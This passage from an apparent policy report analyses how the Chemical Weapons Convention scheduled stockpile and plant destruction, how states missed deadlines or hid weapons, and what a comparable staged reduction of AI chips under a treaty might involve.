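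A government or lawyer applying the text must still look for a meaning, since treaty interpreters normally try to give every provision some effect. Earlier drafts can help clarify an ambiguous term, but here they weigh against reading a common level back into paragraph 15, because they show that the negotiators considered such a level and removed it. Levelling at zero is therefore the most defensible legal meaning, although it adds nothing to the final deadline.

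The sentence might still have been useful when the Executive Council reviewed destruction plans, because paragraph 15 is formally part of the Council's test. Small could have argued to the Council that a plan to keep 22,000 tons until the eighth year was contrary to levelling out, even though it met every milestone. But Small could not have pointed to a tonnage or a date that Large had missed.

### Going faster than the minimum

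The percentages are minimums. Article IV of the Conference on Disarmament's June 1992 draft already included the provision that a state "is not precluded from destroying such chemical weapons at a faster rate". A state with a large stockpile can therefore choose to reduce its stock to the level of another state's.

This would be quite practical for Large and Middle. If Middle follows the minimum, it will have 15,400 tons left after seven years. To match that, Large has to destroy 24,600 tons by then, or 61.5 per cent of its stock instead of 45. If it has destroyed 1 per cent by the end of the third year, it needs to destroy 6,050 tons a year for the next four years and about 5,130 a year for the last three. If it waited for each milestone instead, it would have to destroy up to 7,333 tons a year. Large could therefore remove its lead over Middle three years early with smaller plants, provided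 they were ready by the end of the third year.

To come down to Small's level in the same time, Large would have to destroy 39,450 tons in seven years, which means about 9,760 tons a year from the fourth year to the seventh. It would need a third more capacity than under the minimum timetable, and would have almost nothing left to destroy afterwards.

Cost is therefore a good reason for Large to run somewhat ahead of the milestones, but not to go as far as levelling out with the smallest holders. Large might also hesitate for security reasons, because Middle would not have to speed up its own destruction in response. Small has no right to wait for either of them, and must destroy 450 tons by the end of the seventh year even if Large only meets the minimum or falls behind it.

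## Stopping production and fixing the baseline

The milestones would not protect anyone if states could replace the weapons they destroyed. Small must destroy 200 of its 1,000 tons by the end of the fifth year. If it also made 40 tons of new agent a year, it would meet the milestone and still have 1,000 tons. The milestones would also fail if a state declared only part of its stock, because every percentage is calculated from the baseline, the declared starting stock. The Convention has strict rules on new production and on changes to declared weapons, but it offers much less protection against weapons that a state keeps secret.

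### Closing the plants

States have ten years to destroy their weapons, but Article V requires them to stop production immediately. They may not build new chemical weapons plants, and they have 90 days to close the old ones. Closing a plant takes far less time than building a facility to destroy nerve agent, so there was little reason to allow a transition period.

Under the OPCW text, the owner disconnects the production equipment, seals the pipes with plates called blind flanges, and cuts road and rail access for heavy transport. It may make repairs only for safety, and may not replace process equipment or produce chemicals of any kind. Inspectors first visit between 90 and 120 days after the treaty takes effect for the state. They fit seals and other devices that would reveal a restart, and can return up to four times a year.

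These rules cover any plant that since the start of 1946 has carried out the last stage in making a Schedule 1 chemical, or has filled chemical weapons. They also cover plants for other chemicals that are useful in weapons and have almost no peaceful use. Ordinary chemical plants stay open, subject to declarations and inspections, although some could make weapons. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in 1990 that virtually any insecticide plant could produce nerve agents, which work on the same principle as insecticides.

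States may also make small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection. In the Los Angeles Times' *Army Reveals Its Arsenal of Chemicals*, a Pentagon spokesman said the US Army might keep up to one ton for its chemical defence programme. One ton is a thousandth of the stock France considered militarily significant.

### A second order of destruction

A closed plant can reopen. If Large restarted closed plants that could make 5,000 tons a year, it would have 1,000 tons of new agent in about ten weeks. The Convention's verification annex therefore contains a separate order of destruction for production plants (Part V, Section B).

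For plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals, the rule measures capacity in agent tonnes. A plant's capacity is the most it could make in a year under the best conditions, based on test runs or, if there were none, on its design. A state that destroys a given amount of capacity must also destroy the plants that supplied that production or filled the product into munitions.

The rule sets three periods for destruction: years 2 to 5, years 6 to 8, and years 9 and 10. Over the first two, a state must destroy all capacity above an agreed level "in equal increments", interpreted in the table as half in each period.

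| End of year | Plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals | Other chemical weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction begins | Destruction begins |
| 5 | Half of the capacity above the agreed level destroyed | All destroyed |
| 8 | No capacity left above the agreed level | – |
| 10 | All destroyed | – |

The Convention requires that agreed levels of production capacity be established for the end of the eighth year, but it does not specify those levels or set percentages for plants. This rule is still close to what the negotiators had meant by levelling out. Suppose Large can make 5,000 tons a year and Small 500, and the agreed level is 500 for both. Large destroys 2,250 tons of capacity in each of the first two periods. Both states then have 500 tons of capacity at the end of the eighth year, which they eliminate over the last two years.

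The stockpile rule has had no common level of this kind since 1992. Both orders of destruction contain the same sentence about levelling out, but only the order for plants still has a mechanism that could achieve it. This is probably because a state can demolish a factory without first building a special facility, so Russia's lack of destruction capacity was less of an obstacle. However, the text refers to "levels" and does not require them to be the same for every state. Equality matters less for plants than for weapons, since all the declared plants are shut within months.

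In exceptional cases, a state could convert a plant to peaceful use, but it had to destroy all the specialised equipment and give inspectors free access for ten years afterwards. According to the United Nations, 14 states declared 97 production plants, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted the rest. Only eight states declared stockpiles, so at least six of the 14 declared plants but no stockpile.

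### Freezing the declared weapons

A state could meet its destruction percentages and still become more dangerous if it refilled old shells with fresh agent or moved its weapons closer to a border. Paragraphs 7 to 11 of Part IV(A) prohibit both. A state must have secured its storage facilities by the time it declares its weapons, and after that it may remove weapons only to destroy them. It may carry out standard maintenance while inspectors monitor the work, but it may not replace the agent or the munition bodies, or modify the munitions.

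Unlike the French security stock, a declared stock can therefore only deteriorate, which is hardest on states with old weapons.

Armies also may not prepare to use the weapons they still hold. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that this ban can cover planning, organisation and training. Negotiators added the ban to make it harder for a state to build a secret capability or suddenly resume its chemical weapons programme.

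Soon after the declaration, inspectors check the quantity and identity of the chemicals and the number and type of munitions. They can fit seals as they count, so that nobody can move shells between buildings to be counted twice. Monitoring by on-site instruments and visits at 48 hours' notice continues until the store is empty. The Technical Secretariat chooses which stores to visit in a way that keeps a state from predicting when inspectors will come.

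Inspectors can attach a tag that reveals tampering to a shell and sample its contents later, even at the destruction plant. A state that had filled some of its shells with water would therefore risk being caught years after the first inventory.

### What belongs in the baseline

Because a state declares its baseline only after joining, the percentage rule gives a government that expects to join a reason to build up its stock first and a reason not to destroy any early. If Small doubled its stock to 2,000 tons just before joining, it could have 1,100 tons after seven years instead of 550. If it destroyed half its stock before joining, it could have only 275.

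Even an honest government may be unsure which weapons to count. States can leave out weapons they dumped at sea before 1985 and weapons they buried on their own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried. The US Army counted more than 13,600 tons of chemicals separately from its 30,000-ton stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times. These included test materials and weapons obtained from other countries in wartime, and in a few cases the Army did not know what the chemicals were. If all of it had belonged in Category 1, the 45 per cent milestone would have required the United States to destroy about 19,600 tons instead of 13,500.

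### The dispute over the Soviet stock

Western estimates of the Soviet stockpile varied widely. The CIA (1970) identified nine storage sites with some evidence of chemical weapons activity and calculated that they could hold at most 37,000 to 48,000 tons. This estimate covered only storage space, and the agency lacked the evidence to estimate Soviet capabilities confidently. It had seen almost no sign of production since the early 1950s.

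By 1986, Western military analysts believed that Moscow had 200,000 to 500,000 tons of chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declassifies Details on Its Chemical Weapons, Challenges Soviets to Do Same*. In December 1987, when some Western estimates were as high as 700,000 tons, the Soviet government rejected such speculation, the newspaper's *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* reported.

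When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their agreement in June 1990, the Pentagon estimated the Soviet stockpile at 75,000 tons. The Soviet Union publicly put it at less than 50,000 tons and reportedly put it at about 40,000 in private. American agencies disagreed with one another about its size. The Los Angeles Times noted that inspectors would be able to measure how much the Soviet Union destroyed, but the United States would have to rely on the Soviet Union's own figure for how much it had at the start.

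### The effect of a false declaration

Suppose the Pentagon was right, and a state with 75,000 tons declares 40,000. The table shows what happens if it meets every Category 1 milestone exactly.

| End of year | Tons destroyed | Share of declared stock | Share of true stock | Declared tons left | True tons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 1% | 0.5% | 39,600 | 74,600 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 20% | 11% | 32,000 | 67,000 |
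| 7 | 18,000 | 45% | 24% | 22,000 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 100% | 53% | 0 | 35,000 |

With an honest declaration, the state would have to destroy 33,750 tons by the end of the seventh year. With the false declaration, it destroys 18,000 tons, and inspectors correctly report that it has met the milestone.

The hidden 35,000 tons matter more as other states disarm. At the start, the true stock is 2.6 times the American stock of 29,000 tons. After seven years, if the United States also destroys only the required minimum, the ratio is 3.6 to 1. After ten years, the United States has nothing left and the other state still has the hidden 35,000 tons, which is more than the United States began with.

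Levelling the stocks would not have solved this problem, because a ceiling also applies only to declared weapons. If both countries reduced their declared stocks to 5,000 tons, the state with the hidden stock would still have 40,000.

Much smaller deceptions could also become dangerous by the end of the destruction period. If Large hid 500 of its 40,000 tons, this would hardly affect the other states in the early years, when Large could lawfully keep tens of thousands. After the tenth year, those 500 tons might be the only usable chemical weapons among the parties. They are only 1.25 per cent of Large's stock, and no Western estimate of the Soviet stockpile was nearly precise enough to reveal a gap that small. An incomplete declaration is a realistic danger, since the OPCW (2023) reported that the Conference had found Syria's declaration neither accurate nor complete.

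### Looking for undeclared weapons

The Convention's definition of destruction gives other states some assurance, because it requires a state to convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons and to make the munitions permanently unusable. In the example, the 18,000 tons destroyed by the seventh year therefore cannot be turned back into weapons, even though the baseline was false. But the definition gives no assurance about the tons that never reach a destruction plant.

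The main tool for finding those is the challenge inspection. Any party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Neither of the two states involved takes part in the decision.

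The inspected state would still have some time to hide evidence. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. It must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive. Lorries could therefore leave unrecorded for a day or more, which might be long enough to empty a small store but probably not one with thousands of tons of munitions. The inspectors can also take air and soil samples around the edge of the site.

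Inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over how much they may see. The state can cover sensitive equipment or have the inspectors enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

The greater difficulty is knowing where to look. A government that requests a challenge inspection must identify the site as precisely as possible and explain its suspicion. It therefore needs good intelligence beforehand, which the inspection can then test. Inspectors have no right to search a whole country for 500 missing tons.

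A very large hidden stock would be easier to find. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Reveals Size of Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (1996), the American arsenal of about 31,000 tons consisted of 3.6 million weapons. A state hiding 35,000 tons in similar munitions would have to store and guard about four million of them for ten years without anyone noticing or talking.

States must also declare each production plant's capacity and when it last produced chemical weapons, so inspectors can judge whether the declared stock is plausible. But a plant may have run well below capacity, and a state may have buried or dumped much of what it made. If undeclared weapons turn up, the state must report and destroy them. This lets a government correct an honest mistake, but a government that hid weapons can also claim it made a mistake if it is about to be caught.

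### How the dispute ended

In January 1996 the Pentagon published the size of its arsenal, partly to persuade Moscow to do the same. The Jamestown Foundation reported that many in the West still disputed the Russian figure of 40,000 tons. That figure nevertheless became the baseline for how much Russia had to destroy, and according to the OPCW's *Russian Federation* news page, Russia eventually finished destroying its stockpile under OPCW verification. Because the inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stock, their work could not establish whether the Pentagon had been right in 1990.

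The highest Western estimates now look implausible, but they may have had some basis in past production. A Russian analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website concluded that the Soviet Union had produced many times the declared 40,000 tons and that the burial sites still had to be found. If so, Western analysts could have been roughly right about total Soviet production, while Moscow was right about what remained in storage. The Convention also allowed Russia to leave weapons it had buried before 1977 out of its declaration, as long as they stayed buried.

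## Missed deadlines and what followed

Six states had declared chemical weapons by 29 April 2007, the end of the ten years allowed for destruction, and none had finished destroying theirs. The negotiators had expected some delay and written rules for it. India and South Korea finished within the extra time those rules allowed. Russia finished more than five years after that extra time ended, and the United States more than eleven.

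### Asking for more time

The rules on delay are in paragraphs 20 to 28 of Part IV(A) and mostly concern Category 1. Under paragraph 21, a state could propose lower percentages for the first three milestones if exceptional circumstances beyond its control kept it from reaching them. It had to do so within 120 days of the Convention's entry into force, or by late August 1997. Russia, the state most likely to need lower percentages, did not ratify until November 1997, so it could not use this provision.

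A state could also ask for more time to reach a milestone. It had to apply at least 180 days before the deadline, explain the delay in detail and show how it would meet the next milestone.

An extension for one milestone did not reduce the total due at the next. Suppose Large has destroyed only 1 per cent of its 40,000 tons by the end of the fifth year, and the Conference gives it another year to reach 20 per cent. It must still reach 45 per cent by the end of the seventh year, so it has to destroy 17,600 tons in two years, or 8,800 tons a year, compared with 5,000 if it had been on time. The rule is meant to keep one delay from slowing the whole programme, but a state that is late because it has no destruction plants will have difficulty working faster.

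A state that expected to miss the final deadline had until April 2006 to request an extension, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. Any extension had to be the minimum necessary and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the Convention took effect. The Council would attach conditions, such as additional verification or specific steps to solve the problems that had caused the delay. During the extension, the state had to report to the Council on its progress at least every 90 days.

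The five extra years were a late addition to the treaty. Sergey Batsanov of Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament, told a conference in Rome that the negotiators had already agreed on ten years when Moscow asked them in 1992 to reopen the question. The conference papers are in IAI's *The Tenth Anniversary of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2007).

None of these paragraphs allows other states to delay destroying their chemical weapons when one state gets an extension, although the French plan of 1985 and the US–Soviet agreement of 1990 would have allowed this.

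### The record of eight states

The table combines the Conference's decisions with figures from Thränert and Tucker's *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (2007) and the legal article *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

| State | Declared stock, in tonnes | Earlier milestones | Final deadline, as extended | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
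| Russia | 40,000 | Missed 1 and 20 per cent; reached 20 per cent in April 2007; 45 per cent moved to December 2009 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 | Met 20 per cent; 45 per cent moved to December 2007, reached by mid-2007 | April 2012 | July 2023 |
| India | 1,044 | Met 20 per cent | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| South Korea | 602 | Had not met 20 per cent by October 2002; later date for 45 per cent | December 2008 | July 2008 |
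| Albania | 16 | Later dates | April 2007 (no extension requested) | July 2007 |
| Libya | About 1,400, mostly Category 2 | Joined in 2004 | December 2010, then April 2012 | By January 2018 |
| Iraq | Unknown | Joined in 2009 | "As soon as possible" | By March 2018 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | Joined in 2013 | June 2014 | January 2016, declared stock only |

The Indian and South Korean figures are uncertain. The legal article cites an estimate of about 2,000 tons for each. But Russia and the United States account for about 68,000 of the 71,330 tonnes that the first six states declared, which leaves too little for two stocks of that size. OPCW documents refer to South Korea only as "a State Party" because it claimed confidentiality.

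In October 2002 the OPCW's Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, reported that every state with Category 2 or 3 weapons, which were easier to destroy, had destroyed them within the five years allowed (Acronym Institute, *Compilation of Statements*). By then the United States and India had also destroyed 20 per cent of their Category 1 weapons, but Russia had destroyed none of its own.

Russia knew in advance that it would be late. According to an OPCW decision, its request for more time to destroy 1 per cent of its chemical weapons was dated 1 November 1999, exactly 180 days before the deadline. It had no working destruction plant for another three years, so it could not meet the next deadline either, and the Conference had to keep extending the deadlines.

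In October 2003 the Conference gave the United States until 31 December 2007 to reach 45 per cent, according to the OPCW's *Extension of the Intermediate and Final Deadlines for the Destruction* (2003). That deadline fell eight months after the United States was supposed to have destroyed everything. The Conference therefore extended the final deadline too, but only "in principle", without naming a new date. It did the same for Russia at the same session. Paragraph 23 says that extra time for a milestone must not change the final deadline, but once a country was this far behind, extending the milestone meant extending the final deadline as well.

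The Conference set the final dates in December 2006. The United States had submitted its request that April, ten days before the last possible day, and had asked for the latest date the Convention allowed. According to Batsanov, it warned even then that it might not finish by 2012. The OPCW's *Request by India for an Extension of the Deadline* (2006) gave India a shorter extension, until 28 April 2009, and India finished about a month early.

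### Money, plants and local opposition

Thränert and Tucker attribute Russia's late start to technical, financial and bureaucratic problems. Its first plant, at Gorny in the Saratov region, opened in December 2002, more than five years after the Convention took effect. Russia planned seven plants, one for each storage site, at an estimated total cost of about $7 billion. It took eight years to destroy the first 10 per cent of its stock and eight months for the next 10 per cent.

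Russia still had 32,000 tons of chemical weapons to destroy in April 2007. To finish on time, it would have had to destroy 6,400 tons a year. By the end of 2011 it had averaged about 3,400.

Russia also left its most dangerous weapons until later, as the order of destruction permits. Gorny handled 1,250 tons of blister agents. The second plant, at Kambarka, opened in March 2006 for about 6,300 tons of lewisite. Russia had no plant for nerve agent until Maradykovsky opened in September 2006, so it kept all its nerve agent for nine years after the Convention took effect. The most modern weapons, artillery shells stored at Shchuchye, still had no plant in 2007. Foreign donors had helped decide which plants came first by paying for them, so military planning was probably not the reason for this sequence.

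The United States, by contrast, opened its first plant in 1990, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, and was ahead of the Convention's timetable for years. Batsanov thought this early success had made the US government complacent, leaving technical and military staff to deal with political problems on their own.

Most of those problems were local. Many Americans objected to moving chemical weapons across state lines, so the Army had to destroy them at each of the nine depots where it stored them. It preferred to burn them, but residents and Congress made it develop chemical neutralisation for several sites. Neutralisation leaves a liquid that also needs treatment. When communities in Ohio and New Jersey refused to take the liquid from a plant in Indiana, the Army secretly sent it through eight states to an incinerator in Texas, until protests and a lawsuit stopped the shipments.

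The estimated cost of the programme rose from about $1.8 billion in 1985 to more than $35 billion in 2007. The Pentagon was unwilling to fund faster destruction because it was also paying for wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Two plants, at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, were not yet under construction in 2007. Their depots together held about 2,800 tonnes, a tenth of the American stock. The United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its stock by the end of 2011, but needed nearly twelve more years to destroy the rest.

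Even states with very small stocks had trouble destroying them. Albania had joined the Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes until 2003. Its only incinerator broke down, and by the deadline Albania had destroyed just 38 per cent of the stock. Libya had to stop destruction in February 2011 when a heating unit failed. UN sanctions kept it from importing parts, then civil war broke out, and it did not resume until April 2013.

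### Foreign help for Russia

The Convention makes each possessor state pay for destroying its own weapons, but other governments paid for part of the Russian programme. Germany gave €50 million for Gorny and was the main donor for Kambarka. In 2002 the G8 countries promised up to $20 billion over ten years for securing and destroying weapons of mass destruction, including chemical weapons. Green Cross, an environmental organisation, expected $2 billion or more of such aid to reach Russia's chemical weapons programme. In 2007 it complained that Italy had promised about €360 million and not yet delivered it. Green Cross also helped with risk assessment and public outreach around the Russian depots, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a Milestone* (2017).

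The United States allocated more than $1 billion to the plant at Shchuchye, but Congress attached conditions that Russia did not meet. The unmet conditions led to attempts to cut off the money in 2000 and 2001, and to a nine-month delay in 2002, before Congress let the president waive them. Construction stopped again in 2005 because Russian subcontractors asked for far more money than expected. The plant's opening, planned for that year, was delayed until at least 2009.

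When Russia fell behind, the United States helped pay to destroy Russia's weapons rather than holding on to its own. It had chosen Shchuchye because the shells there were modern and portable, and because the site is close to the border with Kazakhstan. This suggests that the United States was more worried about theft than about a Russian attack.

### The deadline of April 2012

By 2007 it was clear that the largest holders might miss the last date the Convention allowed. The members could have amended the treaty, but a single vote against an amendment would have blocked it, and every state that voted in favour would have had to ratify it. A technical change to the verification annex would have been simpler, but a dispute over that could also have done damage. Thränert and Tucker therefore recommended the method the Council had just used with Albania. Under Article VIII, it had asked Albania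 to correct the situation as soon as possible, without imposing a penalty.

In the end the Conference relied on its general powers. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), adopted on 1 December 2011, covered Russia, the United States and Libya. They had to finish "in the shortest time possible", and each had to give the Council a detailed plan with a completion date of its own choosing. They also had to:

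- report to every regular session of the Council and brief it in a closed meeting
- report each year to the Conference
- invite the Council's chairperson, the Director-General and a delegation to visit their destruction programmes

The Director-General would report separately, using the inspectors' own information. The decision noted that the delay had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to disarm. It did not say that missing the deadline would be a breach.

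Iran objected and wanted the Conference to recognise that the states were not complying, report this to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. It called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". In a statement the following year, the United States (2012) described the decision as "near-unanimous".

Iran had a good legal argument. The decision itself acknowledged that no further extension was possible, so a state with weapons left after April 2012 was in breach of a binding deadline unless it had a legal excuse. Libya's civil war might have been one, but a shortage of funds or a dispute over incinerators is a much weaker excuse. Iran was also right that the new arrangement was open-ended. *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* (Horner, 2015) reports that Russia later moved its planned completion date back by five years, to the end of 2020. Russia finished earlier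 than that, and the OPCW confirmed completion on 27 September 2017 (Russian Pugwash Committee, *Pugwash welcomes the completion of chemical weapons destruction by Russia*, 2017).

But a penalty would probably have achieved little. The Conference could have suspended some of the three states' rights under the Convention, but that would not have sped up construction of the plant in Kentucky. Pressure to hurry could also have led the states to use less safe methods. Inspectors were still at the storage sites and destruction plants, so the other members could see that the remaining weapons were being held for destruction and not for use.

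Thränert and Tucker had feared that if the two largest holders missed the deadline, countries that had never had chemical weapons might wonder why they should spend money on declarations, inspections and new laws. The delay does not seem to have put countries off joining, at least. Syria joined in 2013, and Myanmar was about to ratify at the end of 2014.

### The largest holders finished last

France warned in 1987 that small stocks would disappear early and leave a few large holders until the end. This is largely what happened among the four possessor states that joined at the beginning. When India destroyed its last weapons in March 2009, Russia still had more than 20,000 tons and the United States at least 4,800. The delays made the imbalance worse than it would have been under the treaty's schedule, which required all four to finish by 2007.

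The two largest stocks also moved further apart. The next table calculates what remained from the percentages that each country had destroyed.

| Tons left | Russia | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | 40,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| October 2002 | 40,000 | 22,400 or less | 1.8 or more |
| April to mid-2007 | 32,000 | 15,400 | 2.1 |
| End of 2010 | 20,400 | 4,800 | 4.3 |
| End of 2011 | 16,000 | 2,800 | 5.7 |

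The ratio of Russia's stockpile to that of the United States quadrupled, whereas it would have stayed at 1.4 if both countries had exactly met the milestones. Even the gap in tons was larger at the end of 2011 than at the start. By the standard the American ambassador used in 1988, when he complained that a quick agreement would preserve a Soviet advantage, the Convention had made the United States less secure.

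The United States did not slow down in response to Russia's delays. Its own delays had domestic causes, although it received more time for its 45 per cent milestone at the same session as Russia, which could look like matching. Thränert and Tucker found that technical, environmental, financial and political problems were the only reason for the delays in both countries, and that neither intended to keep any of its weapons for military purposes. Most governments later took a similar view of the overruns, according to CBW Events.

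South Korea is a harder test, because it had a hostile neighbour outside the Convention. Thränert and Tucker report estimates that North Korea had about 5,000 tons of blister and nerve agents, some eight times the South Korean stock, deployed near the border within reach of Seoul. South Korea still destroyed its whole stockpile by July 2008. India also finished destroying its stockpile, although the United States had alleged that China, India's neighbour and rival, had an undeclared one.

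Iran came closest to claiming diminished security in 2011, when it cited a threat to international peace in its protest. But Iran had declared no stockpile, and it was asking for the American weapons to be destroyed faster, not claiming a right to keep any of its own.

### Why the imbalance caused so little alarm

Batsanov argued that the weapons still in storage had lost much of their military value because states had stopped production, closed or converted their plants, and lost the trained personnel and the means of delivery. The order of destruction was only partly responsible for this. The Convention contributed through its production ban and its early deadline for empty munitions, but the percentages for Category 1 contributed much less. They were supposed to keep the stocks in proportion, and when they failed, no possessor state reacted.

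The end of the Cold War is a better explanation for the two largest holders. According to Thränert and Tucker, both had lost interest in large chemical arsenals by the time negotiations ended in 1992. Chemical weapons had none of the political importance of nuclear weapons, and they could spread easily to developing countries. A stockpile a government no longer wants is mainly an expense and a danger to people living nearby. This also explains why the Americans were willing to pay for Russian destruction plants.

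It does not explain South Korea, where the Cold War confrontation had not ended. The country's alliance with the United States probably mattered most, along with its strong conventional forces. Russia, the United States and India also had nuclear weapons. For all four countries, chemical weapons were at most a small part of what deterred an attack.

However, a state with nuclear weapons may still want chemical ones. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but its military planners thought a nuclear threat would not be a credible answer to a Syrian chemical attack and wanted to be able to respond with chemical weapons. Israel signed the Convention in 1993 but did not ratify it. Syria seemed to regard its chemical weapons as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear ones, and Egypt refused to join unless the whole region gave up weapons of mass destruction. In 2007 Thränert and Tucker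 listed Israel, Syria, Egypt and North Korea as the states outside the Convention believed to have chemical weapons.

The states that thought they needed chemical weapons had therefore mostly stayed out. Those that joined had already decided they could manage without them, so they unsurprisingly did not complain of insecurity while destroying them. Their experience provides little evidence about whether equal percentages could reassure a state that still relied on its stockpile. Testing this would have required a possessor like Israel or Syria to join voluntarily and disarm alongside a rival, and none did.

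### Iraq and Syria

Iraq joined the Convention in 2009, too late for the milestones, so Article IV, paragraph 8 left its order of destruction to the Executive Council. Iraq declared an unknown quantity of chemical weapons sealed in two bunkers at Muthanna, which coalition aircraft had bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* concludes that Iraq was not in breach, because the final deadlines of 2007 and 2012 did not apply to it.

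Syria joined under much greater pressure. After a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention the same day. The Executive Council adopted a timetable on 27 September, before the Convention took effect for Syria, and the UN Security Council endorsed it that night.

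Syria had to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions by 1 November 2013, and eliminate everything else by mid-2014. A second Council decision, on 15 November, set the details. Mustard agent and the key components of Syria's binary weapons had to leave the country by 31 December. The Trench (2013), a website on chemical and biological disarmament, lists 30 June 2014 as the deadline for destroying most of the other chemicals.

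This reverses the order in paragraph 17, which gives states the longest time to destroy their most dangerous weapons. The equipment probably came first because it was quick to wreck and because Syria stored most of its nerve agent as separate components, which were much harder to use without equipment to mix them and fill munitions. Mustard agent needed no mixing, and any of these chemicals could have been used or captured at any time during the civil war, so there was good reason to remove them next.

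In the 1980s, China and Mexico had wanted a similar order for everyone. That order was possible in Syria because other countries took the chemicals away and destroyed them, so nobody had to build a plant there first. The Council also had only one state to deal with, so it did not have to keep Syria's stock in balance with another member's. Syria's wish to retain a deterrent against Israel played no part in the timetable.

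Syria missed the December deadline. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American representative, Robert Mikulak, complained that Syria was removing its chemicals too slowly and refusing to negotiate a plan for destroying its production facilities. Syria pointed to the dangers of the war, but Mikulak argued that these were a reason to work faster. The last declared chemicals left through the port of Latakia in June 2014, and destruction of the declared stock ended in January 2016. Even with the delay, this was far quicker than in any other country with a stock of similar size.

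But the declaration was false. The Executive Council later found that Syria had used chemical weapons and had therefore failed to declare and destroy all of them. According to HSToday, the Council asked Syria to correct this under the same provision it had used for Albania. Albania had needed a few more months to finish. Syria denied everything. Al-Bab's *Syria faces chemical weapons deadline* (2020) described how Russia campaigned to discredit the OPCW's investigators as the October deadline approached.

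The OPCW got further only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. In the first half of 2025 its teams visited nine sites, took samples and learned more about what remained, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on such programmes. In July the Director-General, Fernando Arias, asked Syria for new declarations and requested legal authority for the OPCW to destroy any weapons and facilities it found on the spot.

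That October the Executive Council approved faster destruction of whatever was left. North Press Agency's *OPCW approves accelerated closure of Syrian chemical weapons file* reported that the new Syrian government had proposed this and that Russia supported it. The inspectors had questioned Syria's declaration for more than a decade, but they could not begin to complete it until a government in Damascus was willing to help.

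## What an AI schedule would reduce

States could schedule the destruction of chemical weapons because they could declare, weigh and destroy a ton of mustard gas. If they agreed to cut back AI development in stages, they would first have to decide what to count. Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The same chips can run the finished model for its users. A schedule could apply to the chips, the electricity that data centres use, the size of training runs, the weights, or the researchers and their methods.

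Earlier comparisons between AI and arms control concentrated on inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five agreements and institutions, including the OPCW, and drew lessons about verification, voting power and incentives to join, but did not discuss the order of destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors had missed secret facilities. It concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control.

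The chemical case suggests four tests for anything an AI schedule might reduce. States must be able to declare and count it, and they need a fair unit for comparing their holdings. Its destruction must be irreversible. Inspectors need a reasonable chance of finding a hidden reserve.

### AI chips

Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens chips to enriched uranium and the precursors of chemical weapons, because governments can track chips in a way they cannot track algorithms or data.

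The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives states 120 days to register every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The unit is based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

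This unit works as a comparison factor and is much better than counting chips. Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s and 30,000 older chips that are each a fifth as fast, for a total of 16,000 H100-equivalents. If it scrapped all the older chips, it would destroy 75 per cent of its chips but only 37.5 per cent of its capacity. The unit ignores differences in memory, which also affect training, so the draft sets a separate memory limit.

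A harder problem is that a given amount of computing power becomes more useful over time, whereas nerve agent does not become more poisonous in storage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that pace, a state that destroyed half its chips in a year could still train more capable models than before, because the remaining chips would be as useful for training as one and a half times the original stock had been a year earlier.

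Chips are easy to destroy. A crushed chip is beyond repair, and crushing it requires nothing like a plant for neutralising nerve agent, so a state could hardly do as Russia did and blame a delay on lack of capacity. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would supervise the destruction, and a broken chip would count as working until they certified its destruction. The owner could not salvage parts without permission. Chips typically last only a few years, so a halt in production would shrink the stock even if nobody destroyed any.

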